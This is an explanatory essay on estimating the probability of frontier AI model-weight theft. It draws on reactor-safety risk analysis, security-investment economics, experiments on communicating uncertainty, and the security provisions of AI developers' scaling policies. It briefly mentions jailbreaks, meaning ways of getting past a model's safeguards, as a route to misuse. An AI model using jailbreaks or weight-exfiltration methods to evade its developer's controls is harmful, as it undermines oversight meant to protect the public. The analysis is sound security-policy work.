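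In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, chose Norman Rasmussen of MIT to lead a new attempt. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" asked Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's advisers, according to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. More than 50 people worked on the study, known as WASH-1400, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975.

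Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree shows what could happen after a fault, such as a broken pipe. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The team estimated how often each part would fail and combined the figures. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts.

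According to *Reactor Safety*, a set of MIT lecture slides, people once believed that large leaks of cooling water were the main danger and that a reactor would suffer core damage about once in 100 million years of operation. Rasmussen's team estimated once in 20,000 years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300. They found most of the danger came from small leaks and transients, which are disturbances in a reactor's normal operation.

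### The Lewis committee

The study met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they were certain that the study team had "greatly understated" the error bounds, the range within which the true values might lie.

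They blamed scarce data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes, single events that make several parts fail together. Suppose an earthquake or a manufacturing fault disables both the pump and its backup once in 1,000 attempts. The two will then fail together at least ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the estimate for a reactor failing to shut down when it should. The team that made the estimate had taken two bounds for the probability of a common-cause failure, a million times apart, and used their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For bounds of one in 100 and one in 100 million, that gives one in 100,000. The result depends as much on the lower bound as on the upper one, and the reviewers thought the lower bound was irrelevant to the question.

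Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later concluded that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high and its error bounds 13 times too narrow. This suggests that someone could consider the study too pessimistic and still agree that its error bounds were too narrow.

Despite these faults, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. They thought its main value was in showing which kinds of accident mattered most. In one type of reactor, a valve problem had turned out to be the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt, and engineers had already dealt with it in those reactors. The study had also found that transients, small leaks and human error were important, but the commission had not changed its research and regulation enough to reflect this.

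The commission accepted the criticism in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the figures to compare designs or safety requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision. The same distinction between estimating risk and comparing options applies in the three-route example, where the advisers could be wrong about every probability by a factor of three and still recommend the right control.

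### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of cooling water and operator mistakes. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the commission's historian Thomas Wellock, notes that WASH-1400 had identified both as significant dangers. Official inquiries called for greater use of the method, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs, and setting research and inspection priorities. The commission formally endorsed its use in 1995.

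The accident was good evidence for the ranking. Someone who believed large leaks were the main danger would not have expected the first serious accident to begin with a small leak. But one accident can't confirm a whole ranking, and Lewis and colleagues had doubted parts of it. For instance, they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the total risk as Rasmussen's team believed.

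The accident gave less support to the estimate of overall risk. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors in the United States had run for a total of about 300 years. If core damage happened once every 20,000 years of operation, the chance of at least one case in that time would have been about 1.5%, or about 9% at the study's upper bound. The accident doesn't prove that the estimate was too low, because an unlikely event can happen early and Rasmussen's team had analysed two other plants. But it fits the reviewers' view that the team was too confident in its figures.

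### How far accidents resemble attacks

When engineers reduce the danger from small leaks in a reactor, large leaks do not become more common, but a thief might well respond to a new control by choosing another route. Brown and Cox therefore accept this kind of analysis for accidents and natural disasters but reject it for terrorism. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their calculations, and Lewis and colleagues agreed because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

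Other parts of the method apply to attacks as well as accidents. A fault tree can show which steps a thief has to complete, which controls would stop him at each step, and whether a single failure could disable several controls. For example, two controls offer much less protection than they seem to if the same employee can switch off both. Lewis and colleagues also noted that thick walls and backup cooling systems, which engineers had designed for accidents, make a reactor harder to sabotage.

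The comparison with accidents works best for opportunistic criminals, who try many companies and move on when one is difficult to enter. They are unlikely to plan around a particular developer's defences, so a developer can rank its controls against them much as Rasmussen's team ranked the causes of accidents. A state that badly wants one developer's model will look for whatever that ranking missed. Against a state, the developer has more reason to strengthen the steps that every route of attack shares and to keep testing for the easiest way in.

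## The case that boards and regulators need numbers

A security team can rank its own controls, but it usually needs someone else's approval to pay for them. The board has to weigh protection against other uses of the money, and a regulator may have to decide how much protection to require. Supporters of quantification argue that both should see an estimate of the breach probability, p, even if the security team has already decided what to do.

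### The developer's loss and society's loss

In the running example, a theft causes an average of $200 billion in harm, most of it to other people. Suppose the developer would lose $10 billion through lower sales, lawsuits and rivals catching up. Package A would then save the developer 0.5 × p × $10 billion a year, which covers its $1 billion cost only if p is at least 20%. Package B would never be worth its price to the developer, because even if a theft were certain, it would save the developer $9 billion a year at a cost of $10 billion.

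| | Counting society's loss ($200 billion) | Counting only the developer's loss ($10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A beats present defences if p is above | 1% | 20% |
| B beats present defences if p is above | 5.6% | Never |
| B beats A if p is above | 11.25% | Never |

A board that counts only the company's loss has to know whether p is above 20% before it can decide on A. A regulator acting for society can support A at any p from 2% to 30%. The board can reject B without knowing p, but the regulator has to judge whether p is above 11.25%.

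Suppose the board gives p the same weights as before: 0.4 for 2%, 0.4 for 10% and 0.2 for 30%. If it has to decide now, it will buy nothing. If it could learn p first, it would buy A only if p were 30%. A would then bring the company a net gain of $0.5 billion, so the information is worth $100 million a year to the company. Society would gain much more if the board learned p, because a one-in-five chance of A's $29 billion net benefit is worth $5.8 billion. But a rule requiring A whatever the value of p would bring society $9.8 billion a year on average, without anyone having to estimate p more precisely.

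A government could also make the developer pay for the harm it causes others. Even then, at p = 2%, the developer would buy A only if it stood to lose at least $100 billion from a theft, and a company that would go bankrupt first can't lose that much. If the law required the developer to insure against this liability, the insurer would need an estimate of p to set the premium.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

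The best-known formula for security budgets also counts only the company's own loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, describe the information a company wants to protect with three quantities:

- λ, the company's loss if a breach happens
- t, the chance that someone attacks
- v, the vulnerability, or the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security

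The breach probability is t × v, so the expected loss is v × t × λ. If the company spends z dollars on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). The company should choose the z that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the breach probability S by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore stop spending when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

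They worked out the best spending for two families of formulas for S:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how well the spending works. In both families, the optimal amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is usually much lower.

Suppose p is 10% and a breach would cost the developer $10 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that each halving of p costs the same amount, and that the developer can buy as many halvings as it likes, including part of one.

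| Cost of each halving | Best yearly spending | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $279 million | 28% |
| $250 million | $368 million | 37% |
| $500 million | $236 million | 24% |
| $700 million | Nothing | 0% |

The developer soon removes most of the risk when protection is cheap and then has little reason to keep spending, but little or no protection is worth buying when it is expensive.

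Gordon and Loeb also found that more vulnerable information does not always deserve more protection. In one example using their second formula, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. This qualifies the earlier argument that protection is worth more at a higher p, because that argument assumes a package removes the same share of the risk whatever p is. If p is high because a thief has too many ways in, a package might remove only a small share.

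The 37% limit does not hold for every formula that fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which drop some of those assumptions. Willemson found others that keep them all, and in these the best amount to spend can be almost 50% of the expected loss. In a simplified version, a company has an expected loss of $1 billion, and spending z billion dollars reduces it to (1 − z)² billion, so spending $1 billion removes the risk entirely. Spending plus the remaining loss is z + (1 − z)² billion, which is lowest when z is 0.5, or half of the original expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, Willemson got close to 100%.

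In Gordon and Loeb's formulas, the percentage of the remaining risk that each dollar removes stays the same or falls as spending increases. The 37% limit holds whenever that is true. In Willemson's example, the percentage rises because the last dollars eliminate the risk.

The limit also assumes that a company can spend any amount, but the developer in the running example can buy only A or B. If p is 12% and we count all of society's losses, B is the best choice even though it costs $10 billion, about 42% of the $24 billion expected loss.

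In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to include external losses and found that these raise the best level of spending for society by at most 37% of the expected external loss. At p = 10%, the developer's own expected loss of $1 billion would justify spending up to about $0.4 billion a year, and the expected external loss of $19 billion would justify up to $7 billion more.

A board should not use the 37% figure to reject protection for a dangerous model. Gordon and Loeb exclude national assets and "other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic" from their analysis. They assume that a company is indifferent between a certain cost and a gamble with the same average cost, which they consider unrealistic when the loss is immense. A company that dislikes risk should spend more than their model recommends. They also acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the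 probability of an attack (t) or the probability that it succeeds (v), so even a board facing an ordinary loss would have to get these probabilities elsewhere.

### What boards ask for

NACD's *Principle Five* (2026), part of a handbook for American company directors, calls for standardised, quantitative reports that explain cyber risks in business and financial terms. The study *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) quotes a security chief who wanted a common language for talking to the board and found that money provided one. It also quotes a chief executive who wanted messages about security to be as simple as possible.

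A security chief could tell the board what a theft would cost in dollars without saying how likely it is. But a board that knows only that a theft would cost $10 billion can't tell whether to spend $1 billion on preventing it.

Most companies seem to manage without precise breach probabilities. For *Cyber threat*, Crotty and Daniel (2022) interviewed 16 senior security practitioners from financial and advisory firms, all of which used risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood and severity. The practitioners knew that a grid can show a "sea of green" while many exceptions to the company's security policy create risks that nobody sees, but they did little to explain such weaknesses to decision-makers. Some of their companies already used quantitative methods to decide how much capital to set aside for cyber losses. The practitioners still warned against relying on either approach alone,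 partly because people can do a lot of quantitative analysis with little thinking.

A probability is also of limited use to a board that has not decided how much risk it will accept. More than half of organisations have not formally decided this, according to a Pulse Security report described in eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Break-even probabilities can help, because a board that doesn't know what to make of "p is about 10%" can still understand that A would pay for itself only if p were above 20%.

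There is little evidence on whether boards make better decisions when they have numbers. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) says that little is known about how boards decide after receiving information about cyber risk. *Inexpert Supervision* draws on interviews with 20 directors about whether expertise makes their oversight of cybersecurity more than symbolic. Interviews can show what directors and security chiefs prefer, but testing whether a percentage changes a decision would take an experiment. A researcher quoted in Computer Weekly's *Dutch study uncovers cognitive biases undermining cyber security board decisions* has begun testing different ways of presenting cyber risks. He thinks boards too often leave a problem rated amber and assume someone is dealing with it.

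### Experiments with percentages and words

The most relevant experiments come from national security, where officials also make high-stakes decisions about rare events. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the common worry that percentages make a guess look scientific and encourage people to act on it. Participants read short fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. A randomly chosen group saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and the rest saw percentages, such as 65%. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting to get more information.

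| Group | People | Change in support when probabilities were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Officials at the US National War College, all three proposals | 208 | −0.10 points (could easily be chance) |
| Americans recruited online, all three proposals | 1,458 | −0.45 points |
| Officials at Air University, hostage rescue only | 199 | −0.81 points |

Percentages made people more cautious in two of the three groups and did not make people more eager to act in the other. But the evidence about officials is weaker than this suggests. The Air University group read only one version of the hostage proposal, the one that had produced the largest effect in the other two groups. Across all three proposals, the War College officials gave almost the same support whether they read words or percentages.

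Percentages also made people more willing to wait for further information. In the Air University group, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Waiting might help a board considering B, because learning p could change the decision. It could do harm if the board was acting for society and considering only A, because it would delay A's savings without changing the choice.

A second experiment examined the people who produce the estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 people recruited online to judge the chances that 35 statements were true. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases between "remote" and "almost certain". To compare the two kinds of answer fairly, the researchers converted them all to the same coarse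 scale and calculated the average squared error for each.

The error was 14% larger for officials who used percentages than for those who used phrases, and 11% larger among the people recruited online. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their accuracy suffered most when they were most certain. The gap among officials shrank to between 6% and 11% when the researchers converted the phrases to numbers in other ways. The gap was not significant among people whose accuracy was better than the median for their group.

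A security chief who has to state a percentage may therefore be more overconfident than one who chooses a word. Training can reduce this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

### Stated uncertainty and trust

An honest report to the board would give p as a range, but a security chief may fear that "between 2% and 30%" sounds incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only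 the estimate, while others also saw either a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range was small enough to be due to chance. Van der Bles and colleagues combined four of the experiments and found that a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement reduced it by 0.21.

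Those experiments were about present or past facts, whereas a breach probability is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. They then asked 2,309 people in the UK about present or predicted deaths from the disease. In both studies, giving a range had little effect on trust in the number, and stating that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

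If directors react as the public does, security chiefs should therefore be able to give a range without losing much credibility. The verbal statements in these experiments did not indicate the size of the uncertainty, so the results do not show that percentages inspire more trust than a rating such as "high".

People may also pay little attention to the width of a range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, but this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. A board might likewise react to "2% to 30%" much as it would to "9% to 11%", even though only the wider range leaves the choice between A and B open. The security chief would have to tell the board that B is better for society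 above 11.25% and A is better below it.

### What laws and codes require

Regulators could require every developer to state a breach probability, but none of the main rules for advanced AI does so.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, and must then give the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage risk. Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others they expect. They must estimate the probability and severity of the harm a model could cause, but they may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", and the code does not require a separate figure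 for theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they keep outsiders and their own staff from transferring unreleased weights without permission. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to publish frameworks from the start of 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

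| Rule | Breach probability | Named attackers | Described practices | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes | From 2028 |

These rules suggest that lawmakers can regulate weight security without an estimate of p. They need only believe that p is above a low threshold to require basic protection from every large developer. An estimate would matter more if they wanted to require Package B, which is better for society than Package A only when p is above 11.25%.

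An audit can provide a different kind of assurance. An auditor can check whether a developer requires two people to approve access to its weights without estimating how likely a thief is to get past that safeguard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover model theft along with other dangers. It defines four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers and think the top two are not yet feasible.

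A developer could pass such an audit and still face a high breach probability if the standard were too weak. To notice this, the auditor would need some idea of what attackers can do, though a description of the attackers might be enough.

### Numbers that justify a decision already made

Critics of quantification worry that people will choose a number to suit the decision they want. Suppose a regulator has decided to count society's whole loss, and officials know that B is the better choice when p is above 11.25%. An official who wants B can put p at 14%, and one who wants A can put it at 9%. Both figures fall within the advisers' range, so the evidence doesn't contradict either official.

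Within NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight differed by a factor of about 1,000. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that engineers put the chance at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He suggested that the managers might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success and secure its funding. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

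A precise figure can also hide how little its author knows. If the advisers reported p as 11.4% because that was the average of their guesses, directors might take it for a measurement. Some intelligence agencies avoid percentages for this reason. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. In the experiments by Friedman and colleagues, people who saw percentages were more willing to look for further information, which is evidence against the fear that numbers rush people into action. But the proposals in those experiments, including the worded versions, included a warning that the judgements were subjective and based on incomplete evidence, and a security chief might leave that warning out.

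Critics also argue that a plain rating may persuade a board as well as a percentage does. The War College results partly support this, because overall the officials reacted to words and percentages in much the same way. If the board would approve A after hearing that the risk is "high", it doesn't need a percentage to make that decision.

Supporters of numbers reply that nobody can check a vague word. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, American military planners agreed privately that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy described this only as "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. If the report had given the 30% figure, Kennedy could at least have asked why the planners recommended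 an operation they expected to fail.

AI developers' own documents have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The report argues that a company without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit or notice if the company later weakens it. Regulators could also struggle to enforce such wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

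The shuttle estimates support this reply as well as the criticism. The managers' figure was badly wrong, but Feynman could show that it was absurd because they had stated it. If they had called the risk "very low", their claim would have been much harder to refute. A company can also make it harder to choose a convenient number, for example by asking several people to estimate p before anyone calculates the break-even probabilities, and showing the board all the answers.

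Words can be nearly as easy to check as numbers if they have fixed meanings. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared the official vocabularies of climate scientists and intelligence agencies with new ones based on how people actually understand each word, and found that readers understood the new ones better. A regulator in the running example would need only three ratings: "low" for a p below 1%, "medium" for 1% to 11.25%, and "high" for anything above that. A rating of "medium" would be enough to choose A, and anyone who disagreed could dispute whether p was below 11.25%.

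## Whether maximal protection can be had, and what developers do instead

The view that any plausible breach probability justifies maximal protection is useful to a developer only if the developer can get that protection. In the running example, a developer can buy Package B for $10 billion a year. In reality, no leading AI developer is known to have security that would stop the most capable states, and people disagree about whether any developer could get it soon at any price.

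### The choice when Package B does not exist

If the average harm from a theft, H, is $20 trillion, B is better than A at every p between 2% and 30%. But suppose nobody can supply B for several years. The developer can then either buy A or not build the model. Buying A leaves an expected loss of $200 billion a year at p = 2% and $3 trillion a year at p = 30%.

Not building the model means giving up its benefits, so the developer now has to consider how large they are. Suppose the model would be worth $500 billion a year to society. With A, the yearly net benefit of building it, in billions of dollars, is

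500 − 1 − 10,000p

This is positive only if p is below about 5%. The developer therefore needs to know p, even though p made no difference to its choice between A and B. If B were available, the net benefit would be 500 − 10 − 2,000p, and the model would be worth building at any p below 24.5%.

A developer that intends to run the model anyway can still usefully fund research to make B available sooner, even without knowing p. Each year without B costs society 8,000p − 9 billion dollars, or $151 billion at p = 2% and about $2.4 trillion at p = 30%. Even at the lower figure, $1 billion of research would pay for itself if it brought B forward by three days. When maximal protection is unavailable, the argument from enormous losses therefore supports security research more clearly than it supports any purchase the developer could make today.

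### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible". It expected the work to take years and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community. The measures it had in mind included physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that would let people use a model but not copy it.

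Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Thieves also can't easily avoid this control by taking a different route.

Isolated networks are likely to disrupt the developer's work much more. Researchers who train a model normally download software, use outside computing companies and move results between machines, and strict isolation would slow or stop much of this. Delay would therefore be a large part of the burden of SL5, and it is harder to estimate than the cost of equipment. A company also can't buy everything it would need. For example, a government may know which foreign agencies are trying to recruit the company's staff, but the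 company can't find this out on its own.

RAND said that SL5 protection was not yet possible, which leaves open whether a determined developer could reach SL4. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team says that companies are not yet ready for attention from states but thinks they can solve the problem with enough work. The SL5 standard of May 2026 may help settle the matter, because developers with detailed requirements can ask suppliers for prices and dates.

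Maximal protection could actually cost much more or much less than Package B's $10 billion. Assuming B removes 90% of p, we can calculate the highest annual cost at which it is still a better choice than A.

| p | Highest worthwhile price of B (H = $200 billion) | Highest worthwhile price of B (H = $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.6 billion | $161 billion |
| 10% | $9 billion | $801 billion |
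| 30% | $25 billion | $2.4 trillion |

With the larger loss, B would be worth even a very high price, so what matters is whether anyone can provide it. With the smaller loss, a developer needs to know both the price and p.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptably low. As its models became more capable, the company had to move to stronger sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own term and differs from RAND's SL3.)

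Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not get the required protection. It did not need to estimate p, because the model's capabilities determined the required level of security. But the policy depended on Anthropic being able to meet the higher requirements or tolerate a delay.

Version 2.2 also narrowed ASL-3 by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic expected the main biological danger at that level to come from many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk. In the terms of the running example, Anthropic was claiming that these insiders would add little to the expected loss, and its reasons did not depend on the price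 of stopping them.

This argument is reasonable when applied to a criminal who wants a weapon and could get help from a jailbroken model. It is weaker when applied to a state that wants the model itself, since a jailbreak would not give the state the weights. A single insider could also give many people access to a model by stealing and publishing it.

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. By then the company thought it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and cited RAND's judgement about SL5. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that separation. The table shows its security provisions for three kinds of model.

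| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
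| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious research on security, and close monitoring of AI development | Security roughly at SL4 |

Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". Even those recommendations call for only about SL4, one level below maximal protection. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not significantly help even teams backed by the most capable states. SL4 security would not fully support that claim unless Anthropic expects those states to hold back their top-priority operations.

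The recommended level of protection can also change with politics. Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers would no longer have to treat it as a threat to their weights and could need less protection, although they would have to trust the state to keep its word.

### What followed when Anthropic met the threshold

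Anthropic counts the threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

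This did not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4. Its own plan includes "moonshot" research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched those projects by April 2026 and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. The plan also includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

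The policy is firmer about outside review. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and its public version omits important information, at least one independent reviewer must see the full text, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The company based its announcement partly on future models, so people could disagree about whether any of its current models is past the threshold.

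Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development if necessary to contain catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

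These promises would do little to move developers from SL3 to SL4. Several companies have models of similar strength, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a long lead. If every developer promised only to match the others, all of them could keep their promises without improving their security. One developer has to improve its security first, or a government has to require all of them to do so together.

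*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very costly protection or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had reached one. The November announcement is consistent with this, since Anthropic could acknowledge the threshold without having to stop work until it reached SL4. Outsiders now have a more candid account of what the models can do, but they have lost a commitment that would have forced the company to act on it.

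### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

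Theft has a similar structure if several companies hold comparable models. Suppose three developers each have a 10% breach probability, which Package B cuts to 1%. The table shows the yearly chance that someone steals at least one model. In the middle column, a different thief attacks each developer. In the right-hand column, a single thief attacks the developer with the weakest protection.

| Developers with Package B | A separate thief for each developer | One thief who picks the easiest target |
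|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 10% |
| One | 19.8% | 10% |
| Two | 11.8% | 10% |
| Three | 3.0% | 1% |

If a separate thief targets each developer, every purchase lowers the chance of a theft, whatever the other developers do, and the first lowers it by 7.3 percentage points. If one thief can choose among the three developers, the first two purchases achieve nothing, so each developer has a good reason to wait for the others. A state that would accept any strong model could behave like this second thief, but a state that wants a particular company's most advanced model would not settle for a competitor's.

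The collective-action argument is therefore a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a weaker reason not to buy protection that costs money and causes little delay. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers without having to stop competing.

A developer that holds back from SL4 only because its competitors would gain an advantage should welcome a rule that requires SL4 from all of them. Opposing a workable rule of that kind would suggest that it had other reasons for holding back. Anthropic's policy favours outside bodies that would decide whether each leading developer's safety arguments are good enough, and it calls for countries to use similar standards.

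### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers have written similar conditions into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards, including security controls, before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

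Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends about RAND level SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the field and warns that one company's protection does much less for society if others do not match it.

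The two companies that name RAND levels thus agree on roughly SL4 for automated AI research but differ on biological weapons. Anthropic recommends SL4 once a model can replace rare experts, while Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help to less skilled people. They differ partly because they have different capabilities in mind, and perhaps partly because they disagree about how much theft would add to the danger. Neither policy directly uses a published breach probability.

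### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on the security of the company's model weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Anthropic says that no leading developer, including itself, can stop these attackers.

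Anthropic knows its own defences well, so its admission that they fall short is strong evidence. Its claim that the rest of the industry also falls short is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect its competitors' systems. That claim also helps Anthropic, since its own shortfall looks less like its fault if other companies share it.

The appendix names ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, a list of programs allowed to run, and hardware keys for logging in. Some administrators must prove their identity again every hour. The public version omits caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell how well any particular control works, though an outside reviewer who saw the full report could.

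Anthropic also expects defence to become harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from different suppliers, some less secure than others. AI is improving faster than defences, which makes well-motivated attackers more sophisticated. And theft becomes more attractive as developers block easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

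If Anthropic is right about closing those easier routes, blocking one of them can increase the expected loss from theft. Suppose a rival can get half of a model's dangerous abilities by distillation, so that a theft adds only $100 billion in harm, and p is 5%. The expected loss from theft is $5 billion a year. If the developer then prevents distillation, a theft adds the full $200 billion, and more thieves may try. If p rises to 8%, the expected loss is $16 billion a year. Preventing distillation could still be worthwhile, because distillation also causes harm, but the developer would need to protect its weights better than before.

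These trends also affect the decision to wait for better security. If a developer postpones SL4 until it is cheaper, the level of protection that once stopped standard state operations may no longer do so, because attackers will have improved.

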